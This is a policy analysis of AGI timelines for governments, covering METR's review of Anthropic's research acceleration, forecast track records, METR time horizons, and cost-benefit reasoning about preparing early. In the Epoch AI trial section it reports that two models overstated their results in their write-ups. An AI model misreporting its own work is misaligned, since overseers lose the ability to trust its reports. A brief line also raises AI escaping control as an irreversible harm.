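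Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it withheld confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible commercial reason and also a reasonable safety concern.

The redactions matter most for timelines. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A minister deciding whether recursive self-improvement is close would want to check that finding, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, along with its forecasts and its estimates of algorithmic progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR published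 no such forecast, and outsiders can't test the extrapolation against the evidence METR saw.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. During the same period, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed both facts, and admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

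Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A parliamentary committee in London or Canberra would find it much harder to force an American company to hand over its files.

### Asking researchers

Academic surveys don't need the companies' permission, because researchers can ask their colleagues about AGI directly. They are good at showing how widely experts disagree. But most respondents have not seen unreleased models, and few have any record as forecasters. In the 2023 survey, the answers to two similar questions were 69 years apart, which also suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date.

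People struggle to judge even how AI affects their own work. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that developers who took part again needed 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most were less likely to be in the study.

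The first result is far too old to describe current AI, but it still shows that self-reports can be unreliable. If programmers can misjudge whether AI helped or hindered work they have just finished, survey estimates of when AI will do everyone's work need wide margins of error. METR (2026) nevertheless runs surveys of AI use, which it considers flawed but useful because they are cheap and can address questions that are impractical to study otherwise. Governments could likewise use surveys about AGI, despite their flaws, to check whether their own assumption is unusual.

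### The international panels

The International AI Safety Report began when world leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A team of more than 30 wrote the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists read early drafts, then senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel commented on a combined version. AISI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provided the secretariat.

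The European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the advisory panel. So did these 29 countries:

- In Europe: Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine.
- In Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
- In the Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
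- In Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.
- In the Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico.

The United States is missing from the published list, although American companies build most of the models in question and several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, reviewed the text. Governments' nominees gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

In February, Bengio and colleagues described three plausible courses for AI progress up to 2030. It could slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI began to speed up AI research. If METR is right, AI had begun to do so at one leading company by the autumn, though a doubled pace on well-specified tasks may be less than Bengio and colleagues meant by "dramatically". Governments that still use the February text should probably give acceleration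 more weight than they did when it came out.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs and colleagues, covers nearly the same range. It describes four trajectories, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all of them as plausible. Bengio writes in a foreword that the safety report drew on new work by the OECD and by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters. The agreement between the two publications is therefore not independent confirmation.

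Neither the OECD paper nor the safety report is a shared government forecast. Both carry disclaimers that they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind them. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the safety report, but praising its evidence doesn't commit them to any course of AI progress it describes. A government that accepts that progress will slow, continue or accelerate is also unlikely to be wrong, because those possibilities cover nearly every outcome.

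The agreement still has some use, because neither a finance ministry that plans only for slow progress nor a minister who treats AGI by 2030 as settled can claim that the international evidence supports that position. The panels are also the only one of the five sources in which nominees from China, India and Britain comment on the same text. Their main weakness is that their reports become dated, since such a thorough review takes months and AI can change considerably before the next edition.

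### What a motive to exaggerate proves

Sceptics such as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties say that companies' claims about AGI are marketing. An example with invented numbers shows how much a government should discount such claims.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, and the company announces that it has. If the company would make this announcement 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the minister should raise the estimate to 79%. If the company is eager to impress investors, and would make it 95% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise only to 40%. If the company would make the announcement whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 30%.

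The estimate doesn't fall below 30% in any of these cases. A motive to exaggerate can make a claim useless as evidence, but it can't turn the claim into evidence for the opposite. The minister needs a measurement from someone else. If an outside evaluator would confirm a real doubling 80% of the time, and would report a doubling 20% of the time when there wasn't one, its confirmation would raise the minister's estimate from 40% to 73%.

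METR's assessment is the nearest real example, and its conclusion surprised people close to the subject. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evaluators' expectations are therefore unlikely to explain their conclusion.

Which way a company's bias runs also depends on its audience. Investors may reward fast progress, but a safety team may benefit from making progress sound slower when it reports against a threshold that brings extra obligations. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher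 but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but sounded calmer than the number would have.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher about the February edition, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Assuming that companies always overstate their progress would have led readers to misread both reports.

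The sceptics can fairly reply that METR's confirmation is only partly independent. Anthropic supplied the data, designed the version of the index that METR used and decided what the public could read. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks overstate the abilities of its newer models, METR's estimate could share the error, and the lower figure for all developers is a reason to take that possibility seriously. A second investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, with different benchmarks and fewer redactions, would do more to settle the question than another statement from Anthropic.

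## How the forecasts have fared so far

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference that people now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. That year is nearly over, so it should be possible to check the forecast. Few other official statements can be checked yet, because most have no date or one that is still years away.

Commission president von der Leyen had been more careful three months before the budget speech. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that "some expect" models that approach human reasoning within a year. She was reporting other people's opinions, and doing so fairly, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. By May she had replaced "some" with "we" and was making the forecast herself.

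### Three tests of one forecast

Von der Leyen didn't define human reasoning, so the verdict depends on the test.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The best model scored 8% on the full set when Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newer model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise. Even so, hardly anyone could answer three quarters of the specialist questions on so many subjects, so the forecast was too cautious by this test. But exam scores can depend on knowledge as much as reasoning, and even a good thinker would fail most questions far outside their own field.

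Research mathematics is a better test of reasoning, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By October AI had already solved hundreds of other important open problems (Todd, *AI wasn’t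 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI comfortably met von der Leyen's forecast on this test too.

The forecast does much worse when judged on whether AI can invent new AI methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI chose a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It asked models that had never seen the technique to find one of their own that improved performance as much. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the technique and still did not fully solve the task.

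A score of 15% is not close to human performance, though the trial used a demanding standard. It compared the models with a published success, and most ideas human researchers try don't work. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to several competent researchers who hadn't read the paper, and some of them might do no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The trial also used only one technique, and another could have produced a different score.

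If "human reasoning" means solving hard problems with checkable answers, AI approached it in 2026 and in places far exceeded it. The forecast was too early if the term means something close to AGI, including the judgement to decide what is worth trying. The Commission had told its critics in November 2025 that it was not predicting human-level AI, so it still stood by only the narrower reading, which came true. It deserves only limited credit, because a forecaster who doesn't define the test can usually find one that the forecast passes. The scientists who had called the statement inaccurate were right only about the broader reading.

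### METR's measure of task length

Ministers cannot easily interpret an AI's exam score, because nobody knows what a rise from 60% to 70% would allow an office to do. METR therefore measures AI by how long a person would take to do the tasks it can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

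A 12-hour horizon means that an agent has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, and their chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

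The Government Office for Science quotes a horizon of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in 23 months, which works out to one doubling roughly every three months. METR (2026) reported a doubling about every seven months in its original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025.

The three-month figure depends on only two measurements, and the second is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. The doubling time would be 3.6 months at the low end of that interval and 2.3 months at the high end. The 4-minute starting point also makes the trend look steeper. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more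 difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Nearly three of the 7.5 doublings fall within that range, so they required less improvement than the later ones.

METR was also running out of long tasks. In January 2026 it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The pace of growth is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, though the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals.

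Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR times start without background knowledge, like new employees, so experienced staff might do the same work much faster. In other fields, METR has found similar growth but very different horizons. Even in software, AI's performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

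In November METR released an update by Kinniment and colleagues with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week would be slightly below the trend in the British figures, which would have reached about 60 hours by mid-September, when GPT-6 Astra already existed. The difference is too small to show a slowdown, since an error of the size ErnestScribbler describes would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92.

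### Who expected too little

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

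The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate. The Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

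Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue were also too low. Todd, whose forecast was higher than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March thought this forecast was much too conservative.

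Todd is not a neutral judge, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and fast progress makes that argument look better. Forecasters look more accurate in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, while the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two tests of software and computer use were fairly close, and only the forecast for a cybersecurity test was far too low, by 20 percentage points. People who follow AI closely can apparently predict results on familiar tests a year ahead, but they did much worse at predicting when AI would do something for the first time.

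A government that followed the academic consensus would have been among the groups slower to anticipate progress. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. It is too early to tell whether 2047 is wrong, but where results have come in, researchers' errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. Officials should therefore treat such a date as more likely to be too late than too early, and consider how quickly the survey medians are changing as well as the latest one.

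Governments still have reason to allow more time than the executives do. Todd's rule of thumb allows up to three times as long as the executives promise. In May 2025 the end of 2026 was 19 months away, and three times that is 57 months, which ends in February 2030. Todd proposed the rule for short forecasts, so this is only a rough guide to how much later than the Commission's date officials should have allowed for.

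The consensus was also right about something that matters a great deal to finance and employment ministries. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by the autumn of 2026, and there were none. Official statements that concerned the economy have consequently held up better than those about what AI can do:

| Official statement | Expectation | How it looked in December 2026 |
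|---|---|---|
| British experts' earliest date, 2023 | A first AGI in 2025 | Too early on most definitions |
| Slowest British scenario, January 2024 | AI in 2030 still struggles with tasks of several steps | Far too slow |
| French AI commission, March 2024 | No replacement of people in the coming years | Right so far |
| India's Economic Survey, January 2025 | Unreliable systems and poor infrastructure will slow adoption | Consistent with the small economic effects so far |
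| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 | Right on exams and mathematics, wrong on inventing AI methods |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | General-purpose AI still struggles to produce original insights | Out of date in mathematics, still largely true in AI research |

The slowest British scenario was a tool for testing policy, so including it was not a mistake. But AI had already advanced beyond it by 2025, and a department that used it that year as a plausible disappointing outcome would have been preparing for something that could no longer happen. The same may be happening to its successor, Slow Burn, in which AI in 2030 can complete checkable tasks that take an expert days. Five months after Slow Burn came out, METR estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take an expert about a week. They succeed at tasks of that length only half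 the time, so Slow Burn may still describe more reliable systems, but the progress it describes on checkable work no longer looks very slow.

### The range of forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the member of the team who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman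 AI researcher before 2029.

The forecast moved this far mainly because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that speedup by November at under 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures in which it happened, the model's median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in how much research Anthropic automates, mostly gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

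A model that has just been badly wrong is not a very safe guide to the following year, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not establish why it was wrong. Several of their methods also use figures from Anthropic, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the results will be too early.

Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later date, a median of 2040 for full automation, in a debate on 27 November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

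The dates 2027 and 2040 refer to different events, so the gap between them overstates the disagreement. Replacing a laboratory's researchers is a much smaller change than automating the whole economy, which also requires robots, factories and customers willing to deal with machines. In the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Lifland and colleagues, who expect faster progress, give 35% to 65% for a similar capability a year earlier. These estimates are the closest the two sides come to answering the same question, and they differ by a factor of roughly two or three. The disagreement is still serious, but neither side dismisses the other's forecast.

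The official positions are mostly later or vaguer than this range. In the fastest British scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The AI Futures Project thinks something similar could well happen before 2028, so the extreme case British officials published in June was slower than the group's central expectation by November. The other four scenarios do not reach that level by 2030, which fits Erdil's view well. The British scenarios therefore cover the slower part of the range better than the faster part.

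Lord Ranger's dates for AGI, 2040 to 2045, are close to Erdil's median for full automation, but AGI could exist years before full automation. Prediction markets and models based on computing power already pointed to the 2030s when Sarma and colleagues reviewed them in early 2026. Andy Burnham's remark that self-improvement had come a lot closer and the undated warnings from Canada and Australia are compatible with the whole range of forecasts. South Korea's plans rely on there still being time to catch up, which is more likely if Erdil is right.

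OpenAI's own goal lies between the two. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company said it had just met, on time, an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These targets are weak support for a forecast because OpenAI both sets them and judges whether it has met them, though it did follow through on the first.

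### The sceptics' best remaining evidence

The best remaining evidence against the early dates comes from work where nobody can supply the right answer in advance. Hard exams and famous theorems no longer provide such evidence.

METR's November update included some of this work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks need judgement, and the results fit the British officials' distinction between work that a computer can check and work that it can't.

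Real jobs require a lot of such judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability, so a high score on the index did not mean a model could do the job.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They fail at 75% of complex coding tasks about how finished models run. These figures make the "research intern" sound less reliable than OpenAI's September announcement did. They also suggest that the 50% horizon for the company's everyday research is a few hours, compared with about a week by METR's measure.

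The gap is far larger if a company needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from benchmarks that the best models in September should have managed tasks of 26.7 hours at that rate. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on benchmarks and internal data, the gap shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

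Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI ability, not from a direct METR measurement, and Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its models could be well ahead. Real requests can also be impossible or too vague to complete. If one in five is, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length. But such requests would have to be very common to explain why agents also fail at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

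The slow economic effects are weak evidence against early dates. They show that transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, since a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would have noticeably affected GDP and employment. But Todd, who took AGI by 2030 seriously, expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, as did people who expected later dates, so the slow effects don't favour either view. They would be stronger evidence against early dates if AI could already do most office work and companies still saw little benefit.

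The failures of judgement are a more direct challenge to the AI Futures Project's date. A company can't replace its researchers with AI until AI is good at choosing which experiments to run, which Lifland and colleagues call "research taste". One of their methods assumes that research taste will keep improving at its recent pace, which puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. If taste improves more slowly than coding and mathematics, that date is too early, perhaps by years. METR can repeat its test as new models come out, and the sceptics' position will weaken considerably once METR's staff start using evaluations that an AI has designed.

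## Whether to plan for early arrival when the date is uncertain

At the end of 2026, forecasters disagreed by more than a decade about when AI will transform the economy, and governments have to set budgets before they find out who is right. A government that sees only a modest chance of early arrival may still be right to prepare for it, depending on what preparation costs, what it would prevent and what the government would have to give up.

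Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can still reach different conclusions because they have different aims, options, budgets and tolerance for risk, all of which vary between countries.

### Two governments with the same forecast

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a government can spend €2 billion on preparing for transformative AI by hiring people to test AI systems, strengthening cyber defences and planning for sudden unemployment. If transformative AI arrives before 2030, the preparation prevents €100 billion in losses. If it arrives later, the money is wasted. Preparing is worth the money if the probability of arrival before 2030 is above 2%, because 2% of €100 billion is €2 billion.

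A second government faces the same prices but has no experts to spare. To prepare, it would have to take some from other work, such as policing fraud and discrimination, and would lose protections worth €30 billion whether or not transformative AI came early. Preparing therefore costs it €32 billion in total, and the threshold rises to 32%.

If both governments put the chance of early arrival at 10%, only the first should prepare, because it can expect to gain €8 billion by doing so, while the second can expect to lose €22 billion. Their spending would then differ even though their estimates are the same, so an outsider who inferred their timelines from their spending would get at least one of them wrong.

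The first government hardly needs a better forecast, but the second does, because current estimates fall on both sides of its threshold. Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, though neither is exactly a forecast of transformative AI.

The result is also sensitive to how well preparation works and whether it has other uses:

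| Assumption | Net cost of preparing | Loss averted if AI comes early | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation displaces nothing | €2 billion | €100 billion | 2% |
| It displaces other protections | €32 billion | €100 billion | 32% |
| It displaces nothing but averts only half the loss | €2 billion | €50 billion | 4% |
| It displaces other protections and averts only half the loss | €32 billion | €50 billion | 64% |
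| It displaces nothing and is worth €1.5 billion in any case | €0.5 billion | €100 billion | 0.5% |

### Preparation that is useful in any case

A government does not need a forecast to justify a measure that would be worth its whole cost even if transformative AI did not arrive early. Cyber defences may well meet this test, since attackers already use AI.

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published *Beyond the AI Hype*, looked for more such measures in *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators started with more than 40 policies and kept 20 that they expected to work in five different futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own development. The most urgent include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and funding research on AI safety.

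Some of the other choices are less clearly worthwhile if AI progress is slow. The think tank also wants a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models, which would be expensive to own if progress stalled. It warns governments against adopting only some of its recommendations, because they depend on one another. If that is right, a government has to consider the whole programme, including its cost and the political difficulty, which the think tank acknowledges, of creating a unified European capital market. Hiring experts would still help a government that did nothing else on the list.

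Sarma and colleagues separate measures that suit any timeline, such as technical expertise and the ability to test models, from those that depend on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is far away. For the second group, they suggest agreeing in advance on signs that would make officials revise their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks by itself or the automation of more than half of AI research.

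On the public evidence, AI had reached neither mark by December 2026. The best model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person a week, and AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research. But if the length of tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three weeks in about six months. A government that waits for the signs before drafting laws may therefore be too late. Sarma and colleagues make this point about unemployment insurance and retraining, which take years of legislative and administrative work to expand. A government could do that work early and hold back most of the spending until the signs appear.

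### Harms that nobody can reverse

The sum compares a wasted €2 billion with a €100 billion loss without accounting for how easily each mistake can be corrected. A government that has overspent can cut the budget the following year, but nobody can recall an engineered virus, or perhaps regain control of an AI system that has escaped. That is a good reason to prepare at a somewhat lower probability than the sum implies.

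Sarma and colleagues note that this reasoning could justify almost any level of precautionary spending. If the possible loss is €10 trillion, the €2 billion is worth spending at a probability of 0.02%, and no forecaster can tell 0.02% from 0.2%. Caution can also do lasting damage. Badly designed rules may concentrate power in a few large laboratories or discourage useful research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost when research isn't attempted. Officials who invoke a catastrophe should therefore be able to explain how a particular measure would make it less likely.

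### RAND's case for a European plan

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which RAND published with the Centre for Future Generations in December 2025, Negele, Juijn and colleagues made a detailed case that Europe should prepare for AGI. They thought it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even sooner, but did not claim that it was likely by any particular date. They treated near-term AGI as a "working scenario" and asked how ready Europe would be if it happened.

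Part of Negele and colleagues' evidence is that many forecasters had moved to earlier dates. They also looked for anything that would clearly stop progress before AGI. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, and together with larger data centres they multiplied effective computing power by about 15 each year. A shortage of training text no longer looked decisive. Electricity was a more serious constraint, because AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total power capacity. Negele and colleagues concluded that these constraints could slow progress but none was sure to prevent AGI.

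This is a reason not to dismiss early dates, but it doesn't show that AGI is near. Negele and colleagues acknowledge that AGI may require several fundamental changes of approach.

Their evidence about Europe is stronger, though the figures date from November 2025. European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best models. Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and EU start-ups attracted 6% of venture funding for AI. The Commission's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half of what AISI received, although the Office has much greater legal powers and covers a far larger territory. Germany had no equivalent of AISI.

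Europe has some leverage, because makers of advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But ASML relies on American technology, and Europe relies on American military protection, so threatening to withhold the machines from American companies or their suppliers would be risky. Most of these weaknesses would matter even if AGI arrived in 2045.

Negele and colleagues' main recommendation is modest. They want the Commission president to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months. An independent author with political authority and technical credibility would lead a small team and present the results to EU heads of government. The team would work out how Europe can benefit from AGI without losing its sovereignty, how its institutions and societies can cope with rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable.

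They want a report before action because hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could go to waste if the technology changed direction, and Europe might have only a few chances to get its policy right. A report easily passes the test in the worked example, since it would cost very little next to a data centre programme and could prevent a bad investment even if AGI were decades away.

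But a report prevents losses only if governments act on it. The model for such a report is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, and Negele and colleagues cite a count showing that the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations a year later. The advice could also go out of date quickly. For example, a team that finished in June 2026 would have missed METR's investigation at Anthropic that autumn.

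Negele and colleagues also argue that preparing for a fast timeline "builds capacity that remains valuable even if progress slows". That is true of skilled staff and testing laboratories but much less true of chips, as their warning about data centres implies.

### What acting on short timelines can cost

Shrishak and Birhane argue that policy based on speculation about AGI directly costs taxpayers money. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including about €7 billion in new public money, which is about 150 times the AI Office's starting budget. If officials are unsure when AGI will arrive, that seems a poor balance between building AI and understanding it.

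Some of the burden falls on particular places. In the Dublin area, where a third of Ireland's people live, data centres used 48% of the electricity in 2023. Residents there bear the strain on the grid even if most of the benefits go elsewhere, and an estimate made in Brussels could easily leave out this local effect.

Early action can also make Europe more dependent on foreign suppliers, because the chips for its gigafactories would come from abroad. Negele and colleagues share the sceptics' worry about dependence, and think American limits on chip exports may be the most acute near-term danger. They want Europe to consider which AI systems it must control itself. Shrishak and Birhane instead want Europe to stop assuming it needs so much AI. They object to the Commission's "AI first" policy, which encourages organisations to consider AI in every strategic decision.

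These are good objections to building data centres in a hurry and to using AI for its own sake. They apply much less to testing models or planning for unemployment, which need few chips. A government could accept everything Shrishak and Birhane say about costs and still spend the €2 billion in the example.

### Did short timelines delay the AI Act?

Weaker rules would be a more serious harm. Officials who believed AGI was near might loosen regulation to help domestic companies catch up, and people would lose protection from AI already in use. The EU's delay to parts of its AI Act looks like an example.

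The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The delayed rules cover high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the European Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

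In its proposal, which Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei) circulated in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), the Commission gave reasons unrelated to AGI. It said that standards and guidance were missing and that countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. It argued that going ahead regardless could raise costs and slow innovation, and estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million.

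Legislators gave similar reasons in the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). None of its 47 introductory paragraphs mentions the pace of AI as a reason for the delay. One cites technological developments to justify new bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

Official reasons are not always the only reasons. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the proposal as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. The European Commission's own *Digital Omnibus* (2025) slides presented simplification to member states as a way to support competitiveness. Industry had also pressed for more time, and *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE,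 also pointed to missing standards and guidance.

Concern about competitiveness could conceal a belief that AGI is near, but the evidence for this is weak. The Commission said its promise to apply the AI Act in an "innovation-friendly" way came from the AI Continent Action Plan, in which it also expected a leap towards AGI. The standards, however, would have been late even if AI had stopped improving.

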